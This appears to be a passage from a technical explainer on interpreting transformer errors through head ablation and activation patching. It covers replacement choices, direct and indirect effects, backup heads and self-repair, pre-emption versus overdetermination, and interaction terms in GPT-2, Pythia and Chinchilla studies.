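The intervention succeeds in both cases. In the first, it works only through unit 3, which no normal input activates, so we learn nothing from this success about how the network ordinarily recognises class A. In the second, it works through unit 1, which some class-A inputs also use. Ablating a head could repair an error as in the first case, through a route that plays no part in the model's normal correct answers.

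Establishing how often this happens in real models is harder, because nobody knows in advance which route an intervention takes. To address this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models of up to seven billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts. By disabling them, Liu and Chen could tell which successful interventions had relied on them.

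Measuring how far an altered activation lies from normal ones may not catch such cases. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance in every model. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie *closer* to normal activations than those that worked through the model's own computation.

Checking the later layers worked better. Liu and Chen reran each intervention while holding every later MLP neuron they monitored within its range in normal runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. An experimenter could test a repair the same way. If "receiver" loses its lead when the later neurons are held within their usual ranges, the repair depended on abnormal activity.

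In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. This is only partly reassuring, because the same check detected 80–94% of the planted cases that drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. The 0.8% figure also may not apply to zero ablation, because Liu and Chen altered the residual stream on simple language tasks and did not ablate heads, and zero ablation is cruder than most of the interventions they tried.

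Interventions optimised by gradient descent were much more likely to go wrong. Liu and Chen used this method to find a direction in the residual stream that would switch the model's answer. On the "he" or "she" task, 81–100% of the successes came mainly through planted pathways when these drove neurons out of range. They did not test optimal ablation, which is meant to preserve the model's outputs. But its constant is also chosen by gradient descent, so the check on later layers seems worth running there too.

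Another reason to prefer a replacement close to the original is that the score then depends less on the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that the usual patching score contains an interaction term, which measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. This term is also why noising and denoising can rank heads differently. When they gradually moved the outputs of six heads in GPT-2 small from the original value to the replacement, the term grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

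### Direct, indirect and total effects

A head's apparent importance also depends on which of its effects the experimenter measures. An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, which combines the direct effect of the head's own addition to the final residual stream with its indirect effect through later components that respond to its output.

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe how to measure each one:

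- **Direct:** run the model normally, then exchange the head's output for the replacement at the very end, after all later components have done their work.
- **Indirect:** make the replacement during the run, then put the head's original output back at the very end.
- **Total:** make the replacement during the run and leave it there.

In the receiver example from the beginning, ablation raised the margin from −0.8 to +0.2, a total effect of +1.0. If the direct effect was +1.4, later components must have lowered the margin by 0.4. An experimenter who measured only the direct effect would predict a margin of +0.6. The total effect determines whether an ablation repairs an output, though the direct effect helps to explain how.

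*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) instead defines the indirect effect as the total effect minus the direct effect. The two definitions agree if the score is a linear function of the final residual stream. They can differ when it is not, for example because of the normalisation before the logits, so a reported indirect effect is hard to interpret without its definition.

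Gould and colleagues studied a head in Pythia-1.4B that moves along ordered sequences, turning "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "first" into "second". They took 128 passages of ordinary text and looked at every point where ablating the head made the model's prediction worse. They then calculated what share of the total harm occurred where the model had to predict the next item in a sequence:

| Effect | Mean ablation | Resample ablation |
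|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.2% | 33% |
| Indirect | 6.5% | 5.8% |
| Total | 27% | 30% |

In this case the result depended heavily on the type of effect measured and little on the replacement. Judged by its direct effect, the head mainly finds the next item. Judged by its indirect effect under mean ablation, it does more to predict items further along the sequence, such as "third" after "first", which account for 12% of the harm. These figures are shares of the harm, not amounts, so the 6.5% does not show that the indirect effect is small overall. The comparison also covers only one head and leaves out zero ablation, so it does not conflict with the much larger differences that Li and Janson found.

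### Why different replacements find different circuits

The choice of replacement also affects tests of circuits, which are subsets of a model's components that researchers claim carry out a particular task. They usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the model can still do the task. Replacing the ablated outputs with their averages over similar prompts gives the circuit any information those prompts share, such as the fact that the next word should be a name. Replacing them with zeros means the circuit has to compute that information itself.

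Resampling can reduce accuracy more than averaging does. Suppose a model must choose which of three sports an athlete plays, and an ablation removes its information about the athlete. With averaged outputs, the model may choose at random and get a third of the answers right, whereas with outputs from prompts about athletes in other sports, it may get nearly all of them wrong. Miller and colleagues drew attention in 2024 to how much results depend on the replacement, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite their work as evidence that circuit scores vary greatly with the ablation method.

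Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, show that the replacement can also change which circuit a researcher finds. They scored the connections between components in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with a fast approximation to patching and kept the highest-scoring ones. The table compares three runs that differ only in the replacement. It gives each circuit's overlap with the median circuit from seven settings, measured as the number of connections the two share divided by the number that appear in either.

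| Replacement | Choosing a later year | IOI | Matching verb to noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.960 |
| Mean for each token position | 0.298 | 1.000 | 0.808 |
| Value from an altered prompt | 0.571 | 0.182 | 1.000 |

The circuits for matching verbs to nouns barely changed, but the IOI circuits changed substantially. Their overlap of 0.182 means that circuits of six and seven connections shared only two. However, the IOI circuits were already poor, giving different answers from the full model on 69–82% of inputs.

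For the task of choosing a later year, the two circuits are more alike than their overlap of 0.571 suggests. The circuit from mean ablation has 28 connections and the one from altered prompts has 16. The overlap equals 16/28, so the larger circuit contains the whole of the smaller one and adds 12 connections. Méloux and colleagues recommend varying the intervention and reporting how the circuit changes, which would reveal this kind of partial agreement.

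### Comparing the results

When some replacements repair an error and others do not, the pattern can suggest what to examine next. If zeroing the head works but substituting its average output does not, the head may be pushing the same way on every prompt, or zeroing may have put the model in an abnormal state. If the average works but zeroing does not, the head's constant output may have been supporting the right answer, and zeroing removed it along with the harmful part. If outputs from only a few donor prompts work, those outputs may have carried the right answer with them.

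When zeros, averages, the optimal constant and most donors all repair the error, the repair is unlikely to depend on one particular vector. The simplest explanation is that the error depended on something the head reads from the prompt. But these tests are not independent, because every replacement removes the same information from the same place. They would also all repair the output if the head were only passing on an earlier fault. The same replacements need to be tried on random heads too, because general damage can shrink a wrong answer's lead whichever vector causes it.

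Agreement across replacement methods that a head has *no* effect is even weaker evidence. If another head compensates whenever this one stops carrying information, the error can remain whether the head's output is replaced with zeros, averages or resampled values, even though the head was helping to produce it.

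## Why can an error survive the removal of a head that contributes to it?

A model may keep giving a wrong answer after an experimenter removes a head that was helping to produce it. One possible reason is overdetermination, in which more heads push towards the wrong word at once than are needed to produce it. Another is pre-emption, in which one head produces the error but a backup head would produce it if the first were removed.

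The table shows both cases for a model that answers "clock" instead of "receiver". The components other than heads A and B give a margin of +1.0 throughout. Under overdetermination, A and B each add −1.5. Under pre-emption, A adds −1.5 and B adds nothing, but B adds −1.5 once the experimenter removes A.

| Heads removed | Margin under overdetermination | Margin under pre-emption |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 − 1.5 − 1.5 = −2.0 (wrong) | 1.0 − 1.5 + 0 = −0.5 (wrong) |
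| A | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |
| B | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) | 1.0 − 1.5 = −0.5 (wrong) |
| A and B | +1.0 (right) | +1.0 (right) |

No single removal corrects the answer in either case. Under overdetermination, however, each removal raises the margin from −2.0 to −0.5, so an experimenter who records the margin will notice both heads. Under pre-emption, neither removal changes the margin, because B replaces A's push when A is removed and adds nothing while A is present. Removing every head in the model one at a time would therefore reveal neither A nor B.

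### Why the but-for test misses causes

Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that most causal research on neural networks has inherited a known weakness of the but-for test. Ablation and patching both rely on the theory the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, in which an event depends on a cause if it occurs with the cause and would not occur without it.

Mueller borrows a standard counterexample. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the breaking depends on neither. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's does nothing to the bottle, but the bottle would still have broken without her throw.

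Simultaneous causes of this kind are rare in everyday life, but Mueller expects redundancy to be much more common in neural networks, which researchers can often prune heavily with little loss. A redundant component's effect may also be tiny on a continuous scale if the unit that receives its output is close to saturation. Suppose two heads each add 4 to the input $z$ of a unit whose output is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. With both heads active, the output is 0.9997. Removing one head lowers it to 0.982, which is easy to overlook, while removing both lowers it to 0.5.

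It is unclear how often this happens. Mueller concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had shown strict simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Effects in neural networks often add up, so each cause has an effect that continuous measures can detect, as A and B do in the table. But researchers usually apply a cut-off to their scores when they decide which components belong to a circuit, which brings back the yes-or-no judgement that causes the problem. A search for repairs has such a cut-off built in, because the answer is either right or wrong.

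Mueller argues that a model may encode some functions more redundantly than others. If so, a search through thousands of components would keep missing the same kinds of cause, which is harder to accept than missing a few at random.

Mueller also claims that, under pre-emption, ordinary ablation finds the active head and misses only its backup. This is true if the backup makes up for only part of the loss, but in the table B makes up for all of it, so removing A has no visible effect either.

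### Holding the backup still

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a way to handle such cases, which is to test for dependence while holding other factors fixed. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, sets out a later version by Halpern. A set of factors $X$ caused an outcome if three conditions hold:

1. The outcome occurred.
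2. Some change to $X$ prevents the outcome when one holds a chosen set $W$ of other factors at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of $X$ meets the second condition.

Under pre-emption, let $W$ contain head B, which added nothing in the original run. If the experimenter removes A and holds B at zero, the margin rises to +1.0 and the answer is right, so A was a cause. B was not a cause, because A still pushes the model toward the wrong answer when B is removed. The pair fails the third condition because A alone qualifies as a cause. This agrees with the common-sense view that Suzy's rock broke the bottle and Billy's did not.

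Under overdetermination, removing A still gives −0.5 even when we hold B at its actual −1.5. The answer changes only if we remove both heads, so A and B together are the cause and each is a part of it.

An experimenter can easily run this test on a model by recording B's output in the original run and writing it back in after removing A. Every later component except B can then respond to the removal, whereas all of them can respond when measuring the total effect and none can when measuring the direct effect. An experimenter who has no candidate for B can start with the direct effect, which rules out compensation by any later component.

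Holding B fixed shows that A caused the error, but it does not repair the model. B is not held fixed in ordinary use, so removing A alone would leave the answer wrong. The experimenter would have to remove B as well, even though B did not contribute to the original error.

Dyrkolbotn criticises Halpern's definition with a story about poison. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given him nothing, the definition counts her as a cause of his death but not Jane. If Julie's only alternative was to give him half a lethal dose, the definition counts Jane as a cause too, although neither woman acted differently.

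The same problem can arise with attention heads. Suppose head A adds −0.6 to the margin, head B adds −1.5, and everything else adds +1.0. The total is −1.1, and a negative margin means a wrong answer. Removing B raises the margin to +0.4 and corrects the answer, while removing A raises it only to −0.5, so B is a cause and A is not. Now suppose the experimenter replaces B with something that keeps half its effect, −0.75. The margin is then −0.35 and the answer is still wrong, but also removing A raises the margin to +0.25. A is now part of a joint cause because the experimenter put something different in B's place. Dyrkolbotn prefers to treat causes as contributions, so that Jane contributed to the death whatever Julie's options were. For attention heads, this is a reason to report that A contributed −0.6, and not only whether it passed a test for being a cause.

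### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

The best-known backup heads were found in a model that was answering correctly. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small performs the indirect object identification (IOI) task in *Interpretability in the Wild*. One prompt introduces Mary and John and ends just as John gives a drink to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with an average margin of 3.56.

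The researchers described a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Its main steps are as follows:

- **Duplicate-token heads** detect that "John" has already occurred. A pair of induction heads does the same job by another route.
- **S-inhibition heads** carry this information to the last position in the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John", the subject (S) of the sentence.
- **Name-mover heads** attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

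Wang and colleagues found the name movers by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes through the model. They took the replacement output from a run on the same sentence with three unrelated names. Along the direct route to the logits, three heads stood out because replacing their outputs greatly reduced the margin. On average, these heads gave the correct name an attention weight of 0.59. In a separate test of what they copy, the name they attended to was among their top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

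All this evidence indicated that the three heads were responsible for the answer, yet removing them together reduced the margin by only 5%. When the researchers repeated the path patching on the model without these heads, they found that other heads now affected the logits directly. They called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". The researchers had replaced each removed head's output with its average over sentences of the same form with other names, so the backup heads were probably not reacting to implausible values such as zeros.

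The eight backups were hard to recognise beforehand. In the intact model, four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied them, and the other two mainly copied "John", the wrong name. After the name movers were removed, those last two were among the heads that contributed most to the right answer, although an experimenter trying to explain an error would have had good reason to suspect them.

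To find out whether their circuit was still missing something, Wang and colleagues removed the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the whole model $M$, and compared the average margins $F$:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the two margins should stay close for any $K$. They stayed close when $K$ was a random set or a whole class of heads. But when the researchers built $K$ one head at a time to maximize the difference between the margins, that difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the original margin. So even a circuit that includes eight known backups can behave very differently from the model after some removals.

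GPT-2 small mistakenly prefers "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%, when "Mary" also appears twice, for example because an extra sentence mentions that she had a good day. Wang and colleagues did not work out which heads cause these errors. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) also uses the task to study failures, partly because it yields both successes and failures, and reports 79.7% accuracy for the same model.

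### How much do later layers restore?

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, tested whether backup behaviour occurs beyond one small model. They used a seven-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts that it could complete correctly, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They replaced the output of an entire attention layer with its output on other prompts, using 15 of these as donors. They then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the model's preferred token, before and after the replacement.

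For most prompts and layers, removing a layer did less harm than the loss of its direct contribution alone would have done, even though the removal could also have disrupted later layers. When the researchers ablated layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

At the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later components together restored about 70% of the lost logit. This can be enough to preserve an error, even though 30% of the effect remains visible. Suppose head A adds −1.5 and everything else adds +1.0, for a margin of −0.5. If later components replace 70% of A's contribution when it is removed, they add −1.05, and the new margin is −0.05. The answer is still wrong, although the margin has risen by 0.45.

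Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-2 developed backup heads because of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so favors models that can cope with missing components. McGrath and colleagues rejected this explanation because their model compensated for ablation despite being trained without dropout. Their result shows only that dropout isn't necessary for compensation, and it may still have contributed in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training may occasionally disable components by accident, with a similar effect.

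A whole layer is a large thing to remove, so it was not obvious that the loss of one head would provoke the same response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads in several families of models, mostly on a million tokens of general text. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured self-repair as the difference between two changes:

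$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on it. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of models of different sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head.

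Sometimes the compensation was larger than the original contribution, so removing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit. If the same thing happened with an error, removing a head that supported "clock" would raise the logit for "clock", and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that the head had been opposing the error.

Rushing and Nanda are not too worried about what this means for finding circuits, because a few heads matter so much more than the rest that they still stand out after losing a large part of their apparent effect. However, they warn that compensation may be complete on narrow sets of prompts, and that a cut-off may misclassify borderline heads. Both warnings apply to work on errors, where the experimenter usually has a narrow set of similar failures.

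### Where the compensation comes from

Part of the compensation involves no other head or MLP block. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, which gives a smaller factor $S'$ and so enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else responds to the removal, the change in a token's logit is

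$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Suppose a token has a logit of 15, the removed head contributed 0.5 of it, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss, and the logit falls by only 0.21.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this normalisation accounts for possibly 30% of self-repair, though they describe the figure as an indication of direction, not a precise measurement. They calculated it after limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%, and elsewhere they give it as a share of the head's direct effect, which is a different quantity. The type of ablation also matters. For one head in the small model Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the scaling factor shrank in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean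 ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the factor at its original value.

The final normalisation is less of a problem for someone who tracks the margin. Apart from any constant offset, it multiplies all logits by the same number, so the new margin is

$$M' = \frac{S}{S'}\,(M + \Delta M_{\text{DE}})$$

where $\Delta M_{\text{DE}}$ is the change in the head's direct effect on the margin. Multiplying by a positive number cannot change the sign. The final normalisation can therefore hide a drop in a single logit, but it cannot by itself keep the wrong answer ahead of the right one.

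Another source of compensation is erasure, in which later MLP neurons subtract part of what an earlier component added. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one subtracts $0.7x$ in response, leaving a net contribution of $0.3x$. Removing the earlier component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

A small number of neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most for one head's removal made up for 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases studied. But the neurons involved change with the prompt, so an experimenter could not assume that those found on one prompt would be the same on the next. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of the tokens.

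Erasure and backup heads can produce the same null result for different reasons. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with a component that contributes $x$ and a later one that contributes $f$, so the total is $y = x + f$. In the intact run $x = u$, and removing the first component sets $x$ to zero.

| Mechanism | Intact run | After removing $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Complete erasure | $u - u = 0$ | $0 + 0 = 0$ |
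| Complete backup | $u + 0 = u$ | $0 + u = u$ |

Removing a head leaves the output unchanged if later components completely erase its effect, or if a backup completely replaces that effect after the removal. With complete erasure, the head never affected the output, so it would be fair to say that it made no net contribution to an error. With a complete backup, the head supplied the entire effect before its removal, so it would be wrong to conclude from the unchanged output that it played no part. The experimenter can distinguish the two cases by examining the later components in the intact run. Erasing neurons already counteract the head in that run, whereas a backup head contributes little or nothing until the removal.

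In an example from Mueller that fits erasure well, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because without it there would have been no danger. Similarly, a head can have no overall effect on the answer even though it affects a neuron that does. Tracing an error backwards one link at a time can therefore lead to a head that made no difference to the error.

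In the Chinchilla model, changes in other attention layers accounted for a considerably larger share of the compensation after the removal of an early attention layer than after the removal of a later one. By layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from MLP blocks that erased less than they had before the removal.

Rushing and Nanda tentatively propose that backups exist because many components refine the model's current guess. A signal that a name is needed would remain in the residual stream until some head acted on it, so if the usual head were missing, a later one could respond. An experiment supports this: when they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. Those heads also move names in ordinary runs on more general text. "Backup" therefore describes a head's role on a particular task, and the same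 head may be a main contributor on another.

There is evidence against this explanation too. Rushing and Nanda observed informally that later components do not seem to compensate for the loss of induction heads. This can be consistent with the earlier finding that removing the strongest induction head lowered a model's accuracy by only about 1% of its original value, because several induction heads can be active together, and the others then suffice without changing what they do. If the observation holds generally, overdetermination would be more of a concern than pre-emption for the false induction heads in GPT-J.

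### Interpreting a null result

The experiments on self-repair date from 2022 to 2024 and used models that are small by current standards. They mostly involved correct predictions, and none removed heads to repair an error. There is still reason to expect the same mechanisms to preserve wrong answers. McGrath and colleagues measured support for whichever token the model ranked highest, and on a failing prompt that token would be the wrong one. The scaling factor also doesn't depend on whether an answer is true.

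However, a null result is not always a sign of compensation. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (September 2026), Garg and Beck studied how models give correct answers when their input contains deleted, replaced or misspelled words. They describe this as related to self-repair but distinct from it, because the damage is in the input rather than the model. They tested pretrained models of up to 32 billion parameters, but ablated heads only in a small transformer without MLP blocks, which they had trained to continue number sequences.

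In that model, they made attention uniform in four, six or all eight heads of a layer. The table gives the average accuracy over the ten layers where they did this to all eight heads.

| Share of numbers corrupted | Accuracy with normal heads | Accuracy with all eight heads in one layer altered |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.949 | 0.953 |
| 30% | 0.670 | 0.650 |
| 50% | 0.226 | 0.225 |

Garg and Beck conclude that recovery does not depend on any particular group of heads within one layer. But an average over ten layers could hide a layer that matters. The results also do not show that other heads took over, since the altered heads may not have been needed. These heads still copied information from the input, because flattening a head's attention pattern does not remove its output.

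When an error survives a head's removal, the most useful next measurement is the head's direct contribution in the intact run. Under pre-emption, head A contributes −1.5 to the margin in that run, even though removing it has no effect. An idle head would have no effect by either measure. However, a head with a small direct contribution may still contribute to the error indirectly. In the Chinchilla model, early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they acted through later layers.

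Mueller recommends adding a component's activity where it is normally absent, as well as removing it where it is present. Suppose that on a similar prompt the other components again contribute +1.0 to the margin, but A and B are both inactive, so the model answers correctly. Under overdetermination, copying either head's output from the failing run into this one lowers the margin to −0.5 and produces the error. This shows that each head is sufficient to cause the error, although neither was necessary. Under pre-emption, the same test reveals A's effect, provided that B stays inactive.

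An error can survive the removal of head A if another head, B, starts contributing to it once A is gone. Copying B's output from the failing run does not expose B, because B contributes nothing in that run. The experimenter would have to copy B's output from a run in which A had already been removed. Ablating heads one at a time in the intact model also misses B, because its influence appears only after A is removed.

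## How are several heads tested together?

When a backup head keeps an error alive, an experimenter has to remove both heads at once to correct it. Four runs of the same prompt show what the joint removal adds. Let $M(\varnothing)$ be the margin with nothing removed, $M(A)$ and $M(B)$ the margins with one head removed, and $M(A,B)$ the margin with both removed. The interaction of the two heads is

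$$I(A,B) = M(A,B) - M(A) - M(B) + M(\varnothing)$$

This is the effect of removing both heads minus the two effects of removing each alone. The earlier examples of overdetermination and pre-emption give different results:

| Case | $M(\varnothing)$ | $M(A)$ | $M(B)$ | $M(A,B)$ | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | −2.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Pre-emption | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +1.0 | +1.5 |

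Under overdetermination, removing either head raises the margin by 1.5 whether or not the other is present, so the effects add up. Under pre-emption, removing either head alone has no effect, but removing both raises the margin by 1.5.

A joint test can still be needed when the interaction is zero, because removing either head alone doesn't fix the overdetermined error. The interaction also depends on how the output is scored. If the experimenter scores a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, both pairs of heads have an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. An interaction in accuracy can therefore come from the threshold between right and wrong, even if neither head affects what the other does.

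The sign needs care as well. Suppose A locates the wrong word and B copies it, so that together they add −1.5 and removing either one stops the whole push. The four margins are then −0.5, +1.0, +1.0 and +1.0, and the interaction is −1.5. For heads that support the right answer, the signs reverse:

| Relation between the heads | Both push towards the wrong answer | Both push towards the right answer |
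|---|---|---|
| Either can replace the other | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Each needs the other | −1.5 | +1.5 |

A positive interaction can mean that two heads are substitutes or that they depend on each other. To tell these cases apart, the experimenter has to know which answer the heads support.

### Greedy search and Shapley values

A common shortcut is greedy search, which removes the head whose removal raises the margin most, measures all the remaining heads again, and repeats. This works under overdetermination. Removing either A or B raises the margin by 1.5, and removing the other in the next round raises it by another 1.5, which corrects the answer.

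Greedy search never starts with the pre-emption pair, because A and B each score zero, the same as a head that does nothing. If removing an unrelated head raises the margin by 0.1, the search removes that head and continues with other small gains, leaving A and B in place. Either one would score +1.5 only if the search had happened to remove the other.

Running the search backwards, starting with most heads removed and then restoring them, avoids this problem. With both heads removed, the margin is +1.0, and restoring either one lowers it to −0.5, so the effect of each is easy to see. But a model missing most of its heads may no longer produce sensible answers.

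Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide a joint payoff among the players of a game, take every starting point into account. Imagine removing the heads one after another, in every possible order. A head's Shapley value is the average change in the margin when its turn comes:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[M(S \cup \{i\}) - M(S)\big]$$

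Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ heads under study, and $S$ is the set of heads removed before head $i$. The fraction is the share of removal orders in which exactly the heads in $S$ come before head $i$.

Two heads, A and B, can be removed in only two orders. In the pre-emption case, removing the first head changes nothing and removing the second adds 1.5, whichever head goes first. Each head's value therefore averages 0.75, and the two values sum to the full change of 1.5. Under overdetermination, each head gets 1.5 in both orders.

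Shapley values reveal the pair of heads that greedy search misses, but they give equal credit to A, which produced the error, and B, which contributed nothing until A was removed. They measure how much a head matters across all combinations of removals, not what it did in the original run. To tell A and B apart, the experimenter still needs their direct contributions in the intact model, which are −1.5 and 0 respectively.

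### When the partner is the rest of the model

A head can also interact with everything around it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this affects ordinary activation patching, even when the experimenter patches only one head. Let $Y(r,h)$ be the margin when the model runs on prompt $r$ but the head's output comes from prompt $h$, with $c$ for the clean prompt and $k$ for the corrupted one. Then

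$$\underbrace{Y(c,c)-Y(c,k)}_{\text{noising}} = \underbrace{Y(k,c)-Y(k,k)}_{\text{denoising}} + \underbrace{Y(c,c)-Y(c,k)-Y(k,c)+Y(k,k)}_{\text{interaction}}$$

In a transformer, the residual stream and the other heads in the layer always carry information around the head under study. In denoising, all of that information stays corrupted, so any change in the margin must come through the head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this the pure indirect effect. In noising, that information is clean, and the later layers combine it nonlinearly with the head's output. The noising score therefore measures an effect of losing the head that depends on what else the model has available.

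A head's "pure" effect is its effect against one chosen background, and it may differ against another. Suppose an experimenter runs a failing prompt and inserts a head's output from a similar prompt that the model gets right. If the experimenter treats the failing prompt as the corrupted one, this is denoising and the score is pure. If the experimenter treats it as the clean one, because the error is the behaviour of interest, the same runs are noising and the score includes an interaction, even though only its sign has changed.

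The choice of direction can greatly change the results. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all heads by each score and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Matching verb to subject | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
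| IOI, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The rankings agree when the two prompts are nearly the same and diverge when they differ more. A formula for the interaction explains why:

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the head, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature of the margin as a function of the residual stream. The interaction is close to zero if either difference is small or if the later layers respond linearly.

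Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers that a program called Tracr builds from known instructions. In 99 of 129 such models, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or input. A method could therefore do well on these models without being able to handle interactions in a trained model.

However, a close match between the prompts can hide some heads. In the IOI task, where the model has to complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once, swapping the names still leaves one of them repeated. The heads that detect repetition then do much the same thing on both prompts, and noising ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26. If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names instead, no name is repeated, and noising can detect those heads.

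### Heads that the scores misrank

Results for individual heads in GPT-2 small show how the interaction affects a search. The table gives averages over 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair has three unrelated names. L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. A positive score means the head supports the correct name.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Interaction | Noising | Rank by denoising | Rank by noising |
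|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | +2.575 | −2.281 | +0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L5H5 | Induction | +0.020 | +1.062 | +1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | +0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

L9H9 copies the correct name to the output. Inserting its output into a run on unrelated names raises the margin by 2.575, the largest increase for any head. Removing the same output from a clean run lowers the margin by only 0.294, because the head contributes much less when the rest of the model is working normally. This interaction with the rest of the model cancels nearly nine-tenths of the 2.575 pure effect.

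The result for L9H6, also a name mover, is more worrying for anyone looking for the causes of errors. Replacing its output in a clean run raises the margin by 0.473 on average, and only two of the 144 heads look more harmful by this measure. An experimenter who removed heads one at a time would rank L9H6 among the most likely causes of errors, even though its output pushes towards the correct name.

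Denoising makes the opposite mistake. L5H5 helps the model detect that a name has occurred twice, but other heads have to use this information. Inserting L5H5's clean output into a corrupted run does almost nothing, while losing it in a clean run lowers the model's score by 1.082. If a head like this were at fault in a failing run, replacing its output with a correct one might not repair the answer, because the heads that depend on it would still be carrying information from the failing prompt. Running both directions at least shows which heads' measured effects depend on whether the rest of the run is clean or corrupted.

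These scores are averages. For 22 of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit, the standard deviation of the pure effect across prompts is larger than its average, so a head's average score is a poor guide to what it does in a particular failure.

### When removing more heads does less harm

To study heads in combination, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also define a "cross-interaction" between two components. It has the opposite sign from the margin formula at the start:

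$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = M(A) + M(B) - M(A,B) - M(\varnothing) = -I(A,B)$$

The sign is reversed because the cross-interaction is based on how far a removal *lowers* the margin. A positive cross-interaction means each head does more for the right answer once the other is gone. The pre-emption pair has an interaction of +1.5 in the margin formula, so its cross-interaction is −1.5.

The same arithmetic applies to whole groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the other 118 heads, and all 144 together:

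| Heads removed | Fall in the margin |
|---|---|
| 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| 118 outside it | 1.44 |
| All 144 | 3.68 |

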